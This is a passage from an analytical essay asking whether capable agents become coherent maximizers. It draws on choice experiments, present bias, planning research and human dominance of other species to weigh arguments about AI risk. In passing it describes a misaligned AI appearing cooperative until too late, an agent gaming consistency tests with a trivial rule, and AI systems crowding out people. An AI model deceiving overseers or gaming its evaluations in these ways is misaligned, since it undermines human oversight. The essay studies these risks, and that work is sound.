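| About 11 years old | 42 | 2.1 | 62% | 0.96 |
| About 21 years old | 55 | 2.0 | 65% | 0.94 |
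| Simulated random choice | – | 8.3 | 2% | 0.75 |

Violations halve between ages 7 and 11 and then hardly change, even though the undergraduates were a more select group in mathematics and general intelligence. The consistency index changes even less, because the seven-year-olds' contradictions were frequent but small. Sixth graders with better scores on a state mathematics test made somewhat fewer violations, but with scores for only 37 children the difference was not statistically significant. Harbaugh and colleagues warn that a harder test might have separated the older groups. Their test involved no risk, waiting or arithmetic, so it shows only that eleven-year-olds choose between snacks about as consistently as economics students do.

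Ability matters more when choices involve risk, which makes the task harder. *Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment* (Burks, Carpenter and colleagues, 2009) studied 1,066 trainee truck drivers at an American company. Each driver made a series of choices between the same lottery and a fixed payment that rose each time. A driver who takes 6 dollars over the lottery should also take 7, so a consistent driver switches at most once. Moving from the lowest quarter of IQ scores to the highest raised the likelihood of being consistent by about 25%, and by about 15% in a similar series of choices between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. Both results held when Burks and colleagues adjusted for age, race, schooling, income and personality.

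Their explanation is that people perceive the value of an option with some error, which grows with the option's complexity and grows faster for people with weaker cognitive skills. A lottery worth ten dollars on average, for example, is harder to value than ten dollars now. If people also dislike what they can't value precisely, less able people should avoid even good lotteries. The drivers' choices roughly fit this prediction. Those with higher scores more often took gambles that paid more on average than the sure sum. They also more often accepted a small certain loss rather than a gamble with a larger average loss. The drivers whose choices came just short of maximizing their average winnings had the highest IQ scores.

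So the abler drivers seemed to be closer to maximizers in their tastes as well as in their accuracy. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, a 2022 meta-analysis, supports only the part about accuracy. Errors can look like a taste for or against risk. If a cautious person would take the lottery in three of a menu's ten rows when answering carefully, answering at random would lead her to take it in about five and look bolder than she is. On a menu where her careful answer would be seven, random answers would make her look more cautious than she is. A correlation between intelligence and boldness could therefore come from the menu, but abler people contradict themselves less either way.

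People with high IQ scores differ from others in many ways, so comparing people with different scores does not show that making someone more able would make her more consistent. A randomized trial is better evidence. In 2012, Hyuncheol Bryant Kim and his colleagues paid for a year of secondary school for girls in randomly chosen classrooms at 33 public schools in Malawi. The payment, about 70 dollars a girl, covered fees and a small stipend. *The Impact of Secondary Education on Economic Decision-Making in Malawi*, a summary from J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials, describes how the researchers asked the girls four years later to divide money between riskier and safer payments and between earlier and later ones.

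Girls who received the money in ninth grade made more consistent decisions, by 3.3 percentage points in the risk exercise and 3.1 in the exercise on choices over time, gains of about 4%. They were also less likely to drop out and more likely to pass a national exam. The researchers found no effect on the consistency of girls who received the money in tenth grade, whose education had not improved either. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry lists the consistency index as one of the measures. If the points are hundredths on that index, the ninth graders went from a little over 0.8 to about 0.86, about a fifth of the way to perfect consistency. Changes in the girls' cognitive ability, personality and economic preferences explain only about a third of the gain, so schooling seems to improve consistency partly in ways that an intelligence test does not measure.

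### Practice in markets

Traders learn in a different way, since a dealer who makes inconsistent offers loses money to customers who notice. John List's *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003) examined whether trading experience reduces the endowment effect, which is people's tendency to value a thing more once they own it. At sports-memorabilia shows, List gave people one of two collectibles of similar value and offered to exchange it for the other. He handed them out without regard to anyone's tastes, so about half the people should have wanted to swap. Dealers and frequent traders swapped nearly that often, while people with little trading experience mostly kept what they had. List also tested whether trading removes the effect or whether people without it are drawn to trading, and concluded that trading itself plays a significant part.

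Growing up does not seem to have the same result. Harbaugh, Krause and Vesterlund (2001), in *Are adults better behaved than children?*, found that large increases in age do not reduce the endowment effect. Comparing the two results helps separate general ability from practice, because adults are generally more capable than children but most have no more practice at swapping collectibles.

Trading may also make people more consistent in choices unrelated to the goods traded. In another field experiment at a sports-card show, participants took a test of revealed preference in a setting quite different from the card market. Those who had taken part in the market made, on average, nearly three fewer violations than those who had not. Some participants did not comply with their assigned group, so the experimenters could only place bounds on how much of the difference trading had caused, but they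 concluded that its contribution was significant.

Most of the evidence that practice removes anomalies concerns one anomaly, the gap between what people will pay for a thing and what they demand to give it up. Other anomalies seem to survive in markets. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec reported in 2003 that arbitrary numbers shown to people before they named a price kept influencing their prices in repeated markets. List himself found in 2002 that professional card dealers who saw only one of two sets could value a set of good cards more highly than the same set with a few poor cards added. Adding cards cannot make the set worth less, since the owner can throw them away. It makes sense that practice corrects the habit of refusing fair swaps but not this one, because a dealer loses business every day by refusing such swaps but rarely finds out that he would have bid more for a smaller set.

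### Biases that intelligence does not remove

In *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (2008), Keith Stanovich and Richard West compared university students with higher and lower scores on the SAT, the American college admission test. In seven studies, they found many biases that did not correlate with the scores. These included framing effects, in which people answer differently when the same options are described differently; the sunk-cost effect, in which people stick with something because they have already paid for it; and the certainty effect from the Allais problem.

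Other errors, such as probability matching, did depend on ability. If a light is red 70% of the time and green 30%, the best strategy is to guess red every time, but many people guess red about 70% of the time. They are then right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) instead of 70%. Students with higher scores made this error less often.

Stanovich and West think ability helps only when a person notices that her first answer needs checking and knows a rule to check it with. In many of their experiments, each student saw only one version of a question, so she had no inconsistency to notice. Someone who reads that a treatment saves 200 people out of 600 can't tell that she would have answered differently had she read that 400 would die. The truck drivers could compare each choice with the ones just before it, so an attentive driver would see that he had switched back. This difference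 accounts for most of the apparent conflict between the two bodies of evidence. More able people avoid contradictions they can see, but are about as prone as anyone to contradictions between situations they meet separately. The conflict also arises partly because university students vary less in ability than the general population, which makes any correlation with ability harder to detect.

The evidence on inference A is mixed. Random error shrinks as people become more able, so to that extent a more capable agent should be closer to a maximizer. But the certainty effect does not shrink much within the range of ability that Stanovich and West could test. If a person cares about certainty, being cleverer gives her no reason to stop. However, a very advanced AI might differ from all university students far more than they differ from one another, and an agent that could compare its answers to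 thousands of questions at once would notice contradictions that no student could.

### A survey of intelligence and coherence

The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein makes the much stronger claim that coherence falls as intelligence rises. In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023) he observes that people seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they pursue changing, inconsistent goals and sabotage themselves. He also argues that pursuing a single goal severely constrains a system, and that the constraint should become harder to satisfy as the system becomes more complex. Neither intelligence nor coherence has an agreed measure, so he tested the idea by asking people to judge both.

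He recruited 14 people he knew, who all had or were working toward a doctorate and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them drew up lists totaling 60 entities, one of machine-learning models, one of non-human organisms, one of well-known people and one of institutions such as companies and governments. Five people, including the one who listed the organisms, then ranked all 60 by intelligence, by which he meant capability, regardless of how well the entity uses it. Six others ranked all 60 by coherence.

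In a single question about coherence, Sohl-Dickstein asked how well one fixed utility function could explain the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fitted a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity was from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". He did not tell the raters his hypothesis, and he shuffled the list for each of them. He had each person rank only one quality, so that nobody would think about how the two were related.

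Sohl-Dickstein averaged the raters' rankings of intelligence and coherence and plotted one against the other. Within each group (living creatures, institutions and machine-learning models), the entities ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. The groups were offset from one another, with models ranked far less coherent than living creatures of the same judged intelligence. The raters agreed fairly well about intelligence, even across groups, but disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein, who calls the survey a pilot, reports that the relationship was larger than the statistical uncertainty in the averages. But he says the disagreement should make one suspicious about what the coherence question measured, since the raters may have understood it differently.

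The raters may have been judging something other than coherence in the decision-theoretic sense. One critic imagines an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. The oak will not pull the lever when it needs water, and a rat might, yet the oak seems more coherent because a short description covers everything it does. Sohl-Dickstein also suggests that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones, but that people understand fewer of a crow's reasons. Another critic notes that clever agents have more options and so more ways to look disorganized. A person who runs the heating with a window open seems to be undermining herself, but a thermostat that does the same does not.

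The choice of entities may also have produced some of the pattern. Institutions become well known by being clever or by pursuing something steadily, and those that do neither are left off such lists. Even if the two qualities were unrelated in institutions generally, the cleverer famous ones would therefore tend to be less steady. The list of people ran only from about average intelligence upwards, because its compiler felt uncomfortable naming anyone as unusually stupid.

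The choice experiments are better evidence about whether an agent's preferences are consistent, since all participants face the same options. In them, consistency rises with ability or at worst stays level. The survey bears more directly on whether a clever agent's everyday behaviour looks like the pursuit of one goal, and the raters are probably right about people on that question. In 2026, researchers began testing the theory directly on AI models, using repeated runs instead of opinions.

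### Less coherent but more effective

Even if Sohl-Dickstein is right about coherence, it doesn't follow that more intelligent agents achieve less. He suggests that the capability an entity brings to a goal is roughly

effective capability = total capability × fraction applied coherently.

Suppose one agent has a capability of 10 and applies 90% of it coherently, and another has a capability of 100 and applies only 30% coherently. Their effective capabilities are 9 and 30, so the second agent gets more than three times as much done despite being much less coherent.

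Whether this pattern continues depends on how fast the coherent fraction falls as capability grows. If every tenfold increase in capability cuts the fraction to a third of what it was, effective capability still rises 3.3-fold each time. If the increase cuts the fraction to a tenth, effective capability stays the same, and if it cuts the fraction to a twentieth, effective capability halves. We can't tell from the survey which case applies to real agents, because it ranks entities by coherence without measuring how far apart they are. An entity 20 places further down the ranking could be slightly less coherent or far less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein thinks researchers could settle this by measuring effective capability directly.

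The formula also ignores the harm that the incoherent part of an agent's capability may do. If an agent with a capability of 100 uses 30% of it on a goal and another 30% undoing that work, it achieves nothing.

Critics of the post thought that he had conceded the main point. The raters judged people less coherent than amoebas, but people kill amoebas in huge numbers by washing their hands and pouring bleach down the drain. The raters also put the United States Congress near the bottom for coherence, and it still passes laws that bind everyone in the country. A different critic proposed defining general competence as intelligence multiplied by coherence and substituting it for "intelligence" in the arguments for AI risk. He thinks the arguments would still work. He adds that developers select for competence, because a system that can't stick to a task will lose in the market to one that can.

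This is inference B in another form, and it refutes the view that incoherence makes a powerful agent harmless. It is weaker against Sohl-Dickstein's claim about the kind of harm to expect. He thinks an incoherent system would cause harm like that from industrial accidents and misinformation, and that its faults would be obvious throughout its development, whereas a coherent system with the wrong goal might seem cooperative until it was too late. The amoebas fit his account quite well, because people who wash their hands harm them without planning to. Congress is a better example for the critics, because it imposes its laws on purpose even though its members disagree about nearly everything. The critic who raised the amoebas also points out that nobody knows how fast incoherence would have to grow to more than cancel out an increase in power, and anyone who takes comfort from incoherence would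 need to know this.

### Does incoherence correct itself?

Grace argues that a capable agent that starts out incoherent faces pressure to become more coherent, and she describes three ways this could happen. The agent may notice that its preferences conflict and change them. The people who build it, or the process that selects it, may favour more consistent versions. And coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones.

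Her example of the first route is an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for 5 dollars a week. It then upgrades to a 7-dollar membership, which adds morning classes, and accepts a 1-dollar discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays 6 dollars for something no better than the 5-dollar membership. If the program's goals are for its owner to have a good membership and to have money, and it merely weighs those goals differently from one offer to the next, both the program and its owner have a reason to make the weights consistent.

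Grace expects an agent whose inconsistencies have been repaired to want much the same things as before, with less waste. She compares an incoherent agent to a company that rotates through three chief executives with different priorities, expanding into textiles one week and cutting everything outside its main business the next. If the company kept any one of the three, it would move further in some direction, so she thinks pressure toward coherence is also weak pressure toward risk.

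She does not claim the pressure is strong. She notes that people have been around for hundreds of thousands of years and are still insistently incoherent on the Allais problem. That is a good reason to doubt that capable agents quickly become maximizers, though she adds two qualifications. Computers have done in a short time things that took people hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution, and people may have been under some opposite pressure, if hypocrisy benefits social animals.

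Nor does every attempt at correction succeed. In her later essay on the case for AI risk, Grace imagines a creature with these preferences:

- it prefers apples to bananas
- it is indifferent between bananas and oranges
- it prefers oranges to pears
- it prefers pears to apples

The creature notices that its preferences between oranges and pears conflict. It prefers oranges when it compares the two directly. But it also prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas, and it values bananas and oranges equally, which implies that pears are better than oranges. It compromises by valuing oranges and pears equally. Its preferences still form a circle, because apples are better than bananas, bananas are as good as oranges, oranges are as good as pears, and pears are better than apples.

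Suppose a trader offers the creature a series of swaps. It pays a dollar for any swap it strictly prefers and accepts any swap between things it values equally. Before the repair, it pays a dollar to go from apples to pears, a dollar from pears to oranges, nothing from oranges to bananas, and a dollar from bananas back to apples, so each round costs it 3 dollars. After the repair, the swap from pears to oranges is free and each round costs 2 dollars, but the trader can still repeat the cycle forever. Weakening any one of the three strict preferences to indifference would have the same result, because the other two swaps would still cost a dollar each. Reversing any one of the three preferences would have removed the cycle. For example, if the creature preferred pears to oranges, it would rank pears first, then apples, then bananas and oranges equally.

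Compromise is the most natural repair, but it is the wrong one in this example. Grace guesses that repairs fail like this less often than they help, but says she doesn't know if she is right, or if the example is a good model of how real systems would change.

### People who see their own contradictions

People are the only kind of agent whose self-correction experimenters have been able to test for decades. Tversky's students were nearly certain that their own preferences were transitive, including some whose preferences apparently were not, so they evidently accepted the rule. That doesn't show what they would have done if given proof that they had broken it.

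*Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (Slovic and Tversky, 1974) tested whether people follow the statistician Leonard Savage's version of the independence axiom after reading arguments for and against it. College students answered the Allais problem and another problem in which some of the probabilities are unknown. They then read an argument for choosing as the axiom requires and an argument for choosing as Allais thought reasonable, and answered again. Most kept their original answers, and those who changed were no more likely to move toward the axiom than away from it. If violations of independence were slips, explaining the axiom should have reduced them, but it did not.

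Nielsen and Rehbeck got a more favourable result for the axioms in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). They presented several axioms, including transitivity and independence, as rules for choosing between lotteries, and asked participants which rules they wanted their decisions to follow, with money depending on the answer. The participants then chose between actual lotteries. When participants' choices broke a rule they had selected, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them the conflict and let them change the choices, drop the rule, or leave both unchanged. Most participants wanted to follow the rules. Many of those who broke a rule they had selected then made a revision, and they more often changed their choices than dropped the rule.

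The two experiments differ in ways that could explain this. Slovic and Tversky's students heard arguments for both sides, about a problem in which the attraction of a sure thing is strong. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants had already committed themselves to a rule in the abstract, so they may have felt they ought to keep to it, or wanted to look consistent to the experimenter. But they had picked the rule themselves, so this seems a fair test of whether they regarded a violation as a mistake. Together, the results suggest that people will correct their choices to fit a principle they already accept, but that explaining the independence axiom does not by itself get them to accept it. Grace's first route therefore operates in people, but only on contradictions that they notice and care about. Changing an answer in a laboratory also doesn't show that a person would choose consistently a month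 later, with nobody pointing out the conflict.

Before Harbaugh and colleagues settled on undergraduates as the adult comparison for the children in their study, they tried the chips and juice test on economics graduate students and faculty, who knew the theory behind it. In interviews afterwards, these participants said they had cared most about avoiding embarrassing violations, and less about getting the snacks they preferred. Most had chosen all chips or all juice because they knew this would guarantee a perfect result. The others violated the axiom some of the time, like everyone else. The wish to be consistent made most participants' choices coherent, but it moved them away from what they wanted to eat. An agent whose makers reward it for consistency could likewise adopt a simple rule that never produces a contradiction, and its perfect score would then be poor evidence about its goals.

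## How do people carry out long plans with inconsistent preferences?

Laboratory tests of consistency usually last about an hour, which gives a person's preferences little time to change. Finishing a degree or paying off a mortgage takes years, and over that time many people's preferences shift predictably as a reward comes closer. This shift ought to stop them from finishing anything with a distant reward, yet people finish such things anyway. If they do so without becoming consistent, then people can achieve long-term goals without being ideal maximizers.

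### Present bias

Economists usually describe this shift with the beta-delta model. Suppose a person gets utility u₀ now, u₁ next month, u₂ the month after, and so on. She values the whole series at

V = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Delta is an ordinary discount factor, usually slightly below 1, that shrinks a payoff more the further off it is. Beta shrinks every future payoff by the same proportion, whether it comes next month or in ten years. A person with a beta below 1 has present bias.

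Suppose someone has a beta of 0.7 and a delta of 1, and gets one unit of utility from each dollar. She can have 100 dollars on a certain date or 120 dollars a month later.

| When she chooses | Value of the 100 dollars | Value of the 120 dollars | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year before the date | 0.7 × 100 = 70 | 0.7 × 120 = 84 | 120 dollars |
| On the date | 100 | 0.7 × 120 = 84 | 100 dollars |

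A year ahead, both payments are in the future, so beta shrinks them equally and doesn't affect the choice. On the day the 100 is due, beta shrinks only the 120, which can reverse the choice. Delta alone can't cause this reversal, because someone with a beta of 1 compares 100 with 120δ whether the payments are a day or a decade away.

Her preferences satisfy all the axioms on any single day and conflict only between days. A trader can still profit from her. Suppose she holds a claim to the 100 dollars. A year before it is due, she will pay nearly 14 dollars to exchange it for the claim to 120, and on the day it is due she will pay nearly 16 to change back. She ends with the claim she started with and almost 30 dollars less.

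A beta of 0.7 is low for money. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang) combined 86 studies and estimated an average beta of 0.938 for money, after correcting for selective reporting. At that value the 120 dollars is worth about 113 on the date, so she waits for it. She would reverse only if the later payment were less than about 107 dollars. For rewards other than money the estimate is 0.75, which is low enough to produce the reversal in the table. The bias for unpleasant work falls between the bias for money and the bias for things people consume.

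Many people show no present bias. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, asked roughly 1,760 clients of a rural bank in the Philippines whether they preferred 200 pesos now or a larger sum in a month. About fifteen minutes later they asked about the same sums in six and seven months. About 27.5% were more patient about the distant pair, as present bias predicts, but 19.8% were less patient. Ashraf and colleagues think the second group's answers are mostly noise. If so, noise probably accounts for some of the first group's answers too.

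### Locking the money away

A person who knows she will change her mind can act in advance. The woman in the table should be willing to pay up to 14 dollars today for a contract she can't undo that gives her the 120 dollars. Economists call this a commitment device. Someone who does not expect to change her mind sees no reason to buy one.

Ashraf and colleagues tested whether people want commitment devices and whether the devices work. Working with a bank, they offered a new savings account to 710 randomly chosen clients. Each client chose a date or a target sum, and the bank held the money until that date or until the balance reached the target, except in case of a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move away. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, so it differed only in the restriction. For a small fee, clients could also get a locked coin box to keep at home,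 to which only the bank had the key.

Of the 710 people, 202 opened an account (28.4%), and 167 of these took the box. Women whose survey answers showed present bias were about 16 percentage points more likely to open one than other women. For men the difference was small and could have been due to chance. Ashraf and colleagues suggest that women in the region usually run the household's finances, so they have more reason to notice the problem and look for a solution. Some women may also have wanted a lock to keep money away from relatives.

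After a year, the average balance of everyone who got the offer, including those who turned it down, had risen by 411 pesos (about 8 dollars) more than the control group's, or roughly 81% of what they had held before. The evidence that the lock itself caused this gain is weaker than this figure suggests. Another group of clients got the same visit and the same encouragement to set a savings goal, but no new account, and the difference between their average balance and that of the clients who got the offer was not statistically significant. More of the clients who got the offer did raise their savings by at least a fifth. The gain had also shrunk after 32 months, when balances were about 33% higher than the control group's, a difference that could have been due to chance.

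The clients used their accounts very unevenly. Half the accounts never held more than the opening deposit of 100 pesos, because the lock restricted withdrawals but didn't require further deposits. Clients could have solved this with automatic transfers from another account, but only 2 of the 202 asked for them, and many of the others said they did not use their other accounts regularly enough.

Present bias can also lead people to choose commitments badly. In an experiment with 913 participants, the economist Anett John offered low-income people in the Philippines a savings account with regular instalments. Each client chose her own savings plan and the penalty for missing it. Average savings rose a great deal, but 55% of clients defaulted and lost money. John thinks they probably chose penalties too small to hold them to the plan. She suggests that they knew they needed help but underestimated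 how much.

### Plans that stay settled

Most long projects involve no lock or penalty. Suppose a chapter of a thesis takes 10 units of effort on the day the student writes it and brings 12 units of benefit later. With a beta of 0.7, writing it today is worth 0.7 × 12 − 10 = −1.6 to her, while writing it tomorrow is worth 0.7 × (12 − 10) = 1.4. So she decides to write it tomorrow, but the next morning she faces the same choice and puts it off again. She could do this for years while sincerely intending to write the chapter.

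A person with inconsistent preferences can carry out a long plan if she decides once and does not reconsider. The philosopher Michael Bratman, who set out his theory of intention in 1987, holds that intentions serve this purpose. According to a review of his later essays, *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Bratman thinks that a plan governs what a person does after she adopts it, and that she needs a special reason to give it up. Her plans usually start as sketches, and she fills in the details when the time comes. Her plans must also be consistent with one another and with her beliefs about the world.

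On this account, an intention affects her later thinking in two ways. If she has settled on studying law, she has to work out things such as how to pay the fees. She can also dismiss a job with fixed daytime hours without evaluating it, because it is incompatible with the plan. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) uses the theory to specify part of an artificial agent with limited time to reason. A major role of the agent's plans is to limit how much further reasoning it has to do.

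An ideal maximizer does not need intentions of this kind. It reasons without time or effort and its preferences do not reverse, so it could reconsider every question each morning and reach the same answer unless it had learned something new. People think slowly and change their minds, and either trait is enough to make intentions useful.

On the morning itself, the student would do better by her current preferences to wait, so it is hard to say why she should keep to her plan. Under expected-utility theory applied to that morning alone, she should put the chapter off. Bratman would say that she reasons badly if she drops the plan without a special reason. But she should sometimes reconsider, for example if her house is on fire. One suggested rule is to reconsider a plan only when a conflicting option is clearly valuable and she can see this with almost no thought. She can see without calculation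 that she should leave a burning house, but she would have to weigh her options to decide whether tomorrow is a better day for writing.

The points above describe what good planning requires, but they don't show how often people manage it. The savings accounts suggest that many do not. Half the clients never made a second deposit, even though they had named a goal and written it on a certificate.

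### How many moves ahead people plan

Keeping to a plan only helps if the plan is good, and finding a good plan requires looking ahead. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) measured how far people look ahead in a board game. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, too many for anyone to work through, but it is simple enough for a computer model to imitate a player.

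Their model plays in roughly these steps:

1. It scores a position quickly by counting features, such as three of a player's pieces in a line with a gap, and weighting each kind.
2. It tries out promising moves, scores the positions that result, and assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the player.
3. It extends the line of play that currently looks best, drops lines that look poor, and repeats.
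4. It sometimes overlooks a feature, as a distracted person would.

The model was fitted to each player separately, so that its moves matched that person's as closely as possible. It then predicted about 41% of the moves not used in the fitting, far more than guessing among the empty squares would. It also partly predicted how long people took to move and where they looked on the board. Planning depth is the length of the best line of play that the model has found when it stops searching.

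The fitted depth was usually 4 to 6 moves, counting both players' moves, so a person planned only two or three of her own. In one experiment, 30 people played five sessions, and their depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session. Their playing strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale, which is used for chess ratings. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer features. Among 1,000 people who played a version of the game on their phones, depth rose by nearly a move over their first hundred games.

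These depths are probably a little high. They exceed what players report and what earlier studies found, partly because the model often keeps searching after its choice has stopped changing. A version that stops sooner gives lower figures, though depth still rises with expertise. The later moves in a line are also vaguer than the first few. In another experiment, players had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move, and with more time they planned deeper but didn't play better. According to the model, they also overlooked more features when they had 20 seconds, which cancelled the benefit of planning deeper.

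Psychologists have long disputed whether experts win by searching further or by recognizing patterns, and *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) discusses the game as new evidence. The two explanations may be hard to separate, because better players were also better at reconstructing the game's important features from memory, and someone who takes in a position faster can examine more positions in the same time.

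A good player in a simple game looks perhaps half a dozen moves ahead, while a career takes many thousands of steps. People use subgoals to plan that much further ahead. If a project takes 125 steps, with ten options at each, looking five steps ahead means comparing 10⁵, or 100,000, sequences, but looking through the whole project would mean comparing 10¹²⁵. A planner can instead divide the project into five stages, each stage into five parts, and each part into five steps. She then makes one search over the stages, five over the parts and 25 over the steps. With ten options at every level, these 31 searches cover 3.1 million sequences. She will usually miss the best route, because she fixes the stages before she knows how the steps within them will turn out, but she gets a workable route, which is often enough.

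Subgoals help with present bias too, but only if reaching one feels good straight away. Bringing the benefit of the thesis chapter forward from next year to next month changes nothing when delta is 1, since beta discounts it equally at either date. If finishing the chapter also brings 2 units of satisfaction on the day, writing it is worth 2 + 8.4 − 10 = 0.4, and the student starts.

### Organizations

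Other people can both hold someone to a plan and provide the reward for following it. The bank that kept the key to the coin boxes was a small example. Ashraf and colleagues mention older ones, such as Christmas clubs in the early twentieth-century United States, which held members to a schedule of deposits. In many poor countries, people join savings groups in which everyone pays into a common pot and members take turns collecting it.

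The economists Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler designed an American workplace plan in which employees agreed to put part of their future pay rises into a pension. They were free to leave the plan, but most stayed, and their saving rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of income over 40 months. Because employees chose whether to join, those who did may already have been keener to save. Still, the plan suits a present-biased person well, because she gives up money she does not have yet and would have to make some effort to stop.

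Employers do something similar for work. An engineer on a bridge that will open in ten years gets her salary every month, so she does not need the distant opening to motivate her. If she loses interest, a manager notices, and if she leaves, someone else takes over her drawings. The bridge therefore gets built without any one person sticking to the plan for ten years. This evidence is everyday observation, which is weaker than a randomized trial, and organizations abandon many projects. Organizations are not consistent agents either, since their members want different things. But a legislature can keep a road programme going for decades if enough members vote for its budget each year, whatever their reasons.

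### Obvious steps that people do not take

Anna Salamon (2010), in *Humans are not automatically strategic*, argues that people mostly don't compensate well for their inconsistency. She was replying to a post about an aspiring comedian who prepares by watching reruns of a television cartoon, and she thinks most people pursue most of their goals in much the same way. Her examples include people who train for years to earn more money without spending a few hours comparing salaries, and people who type all day with two fingers but never try a typing course.

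Salamon lists things that people would do if they were really trying to reach a goal, but that they do not do automatically. They would ask what they were trying to achieve and how they could tell whether they had achieved it. They would find out how others had managed it, test methods outside their habits, track which worked, and put most of their effort into those. They would also check that they really wanted the goal. She says people instead act from habit or impulse, or remember the goal and pick an action that feels associated with it. *Humans are not automatically strategic inner work edition*, a 2026 follow-up, gives the example of people who want to learn Chinese and download a language app.

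Her explanation differs from present bias. A child who has never studied calculus fails a calculus test because most possible answers are wrong and nothing guides him to the right ones. Most ways of pursuing a goal are likewise ineffective, and she thinks neither evolution nor culture has pushed people hard toward the few that work. She adds that people's ability to reason in words is more capable than the systems that move them to act, so someone can know that a glass floor is safe and still be afraid to step on it.

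The essay offers examples but no measurements, and its examples show people doing badly. Present bias could also explain several of them, since learning to type properly takes effort now and brings benefits later. But Salamon's observation fits the rest of the evidence. People carry out long plans best where someone else has already taken the steps on her list. A medical school sets its students' goals, chooses the methods, and tests the students every few months. The same students may never have compared pay across specialties, because nobody required them to.

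### What long plans require

To finish a long project, a person needs subgoals that stay fixed long enough to reach, enough search to choose sensible steps toward each one, and a way to notice and correct mistakes. An ideal maximizer would have all of these, but people get them separately, through means such as habits, written plans, locked savings accounts and managers. They do not need a single utility function that weighs a thesis against children and a garden, or that values next year's money the same way every day. The same means help with harmful plans, such as taking over a country, as well as ordinary ones, such as saving for a wedding.

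Present bias also affects large matters, yet people still complete careers and build bridges. This supports inference A in one respect, because the earlier evidence left open the possibility that people depart from maximization only in small matters, such as bets that differ by a few cents, and that ambitious projects require consistency. An AI system might likewise finish long tasks without one fixed utility function.

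The evidence also weakens inference A in two other ways. Inference A treats people as highly capable learned agents, but much of their ability to carry out long plans belongs to organizations, whose rules and deadlines people designed. Individuals on their own seem much less capable over long periods, judging by Salamon's essay and the untouched savings accounts. If so, human achievement is weaker evidence about what a single learned agent can do without becoming more consistent.

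Every aid to long plans makes behaviour more like a maximizer's within the project. Once a bank has locked up a client's money, for example, the money goes where she wanted it to go a year earlier, even if she has since changed her mind. An agent that works reliably on one task for a long time will have to behave in that task as though it had a stable goal, wherever the stability comes from. According to Salamon, people fall short because nothing has pushed them hard enough toward effective methods. Developers apply that sort of push when they train AI systems on whether they complete long tasks.

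## How strongly do people seek power and resources?

The habits and institutions that help people finish a degree also help them take over a company or a country. Inference B depends on people having used them to gain power often enough, and with enough harm to others, that an AI system no more consistent than people would still be worth fearing.

Grace's remark that people are already alarmingly like maximizers is a single line in a long essay that mostly doubts the usual case for AI risk. She doesn't develop it, but the argument is easy to fill in. People have goals that last some years, a rough sense of what would be useful, and some ability to get others to help. With no more than that, they have wiped out other species and overthrown other people's governments, so an AI system with only the same traits might do similar harm.

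The problem with this argument is that "people" can mean the species, a group such as an army or a company, or a single person. Humanity could dominate the planet even if very few individuals wanted to dominate anything.

### The species

*The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates the mass of every major group of living things, measured in carbon. People come to about 0.06 billion tonnes, livestock to 0.1 and all wild mammals to 0.007, which makes people about 36% of the mass of mammals and wild mammals about 4%. The statistics site Our World in Data, which also uses newer counts of wild mammals, gives 36% for people, 59% for livestock and 5% for wild mammals.

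People have caused much of this imbalance. They contributed to the extinctions that removed about half of all large land mammal species between roughly 50,000 and 3,000 years ago. Bar-On and colleagues put the mass of wild land mammals before these extinctions at about seven times today's, but warn that the earlier figure is very hard to estimate. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* criticizes journalists and campaigners for mostly ignoring this warning.

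The change since 1850 is better documented. According to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025), wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in 1850, roughly as much as people and their domesticated mammals together. People and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, while wild mammals weigh less than half as much as they did in 1850. The Weizmann Institute, where Greenspoon works, reports that the mass of humanity alone has risen by roughly 700% since 1850.

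Mass is a poor measure of power. A single species of Antarctic krill weighs nearly as much as humanity, and so do the world's termites. Cattle and pigs outweigh people, but people decide how many cattle there will be and where wild animals can live.

This outcome could have happened without anyone seeking it. A rise of 700% is an eightfold increase, which over 175 years takes growth of only about 1.2% a year. Farmers cleared fields to feed their families, and whalers killed whales to sell the oil. The mass of wild marine mammals fell by about 70%, although few of the people responsible can have cared about that total. The effects on land and whales would have been much the same whether the farmers and whalers were ideal maximizers with modest goals or people who violated expected utility theory on every Allais problem.

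Grace gives another reason not to infer how clever or ambitious individual humans are from the power of the species. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water. Bob can order drinks from across the ocean, because he has inherited the discoveries of millions of people and can trade with millions more. Bob has far more power than Alice, but he is neither cleverer nor more ambitious.

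Humans are therefore weak evidence for power-seeking, which means trying to gain or keep control. They are better evidence for the worry that a large population of AI systems with ordinary goals might crowd people out. Other mammals lost most of their land and numbers to humans, who mostly weren't trying to take anything from them. Even so, crowding out usually doesn't lead to extinction. Greenspoon and colleagues note that about 2% of marine mammal species went extinct over the period in which the group lost 70% of its total mass.

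### Conquerors

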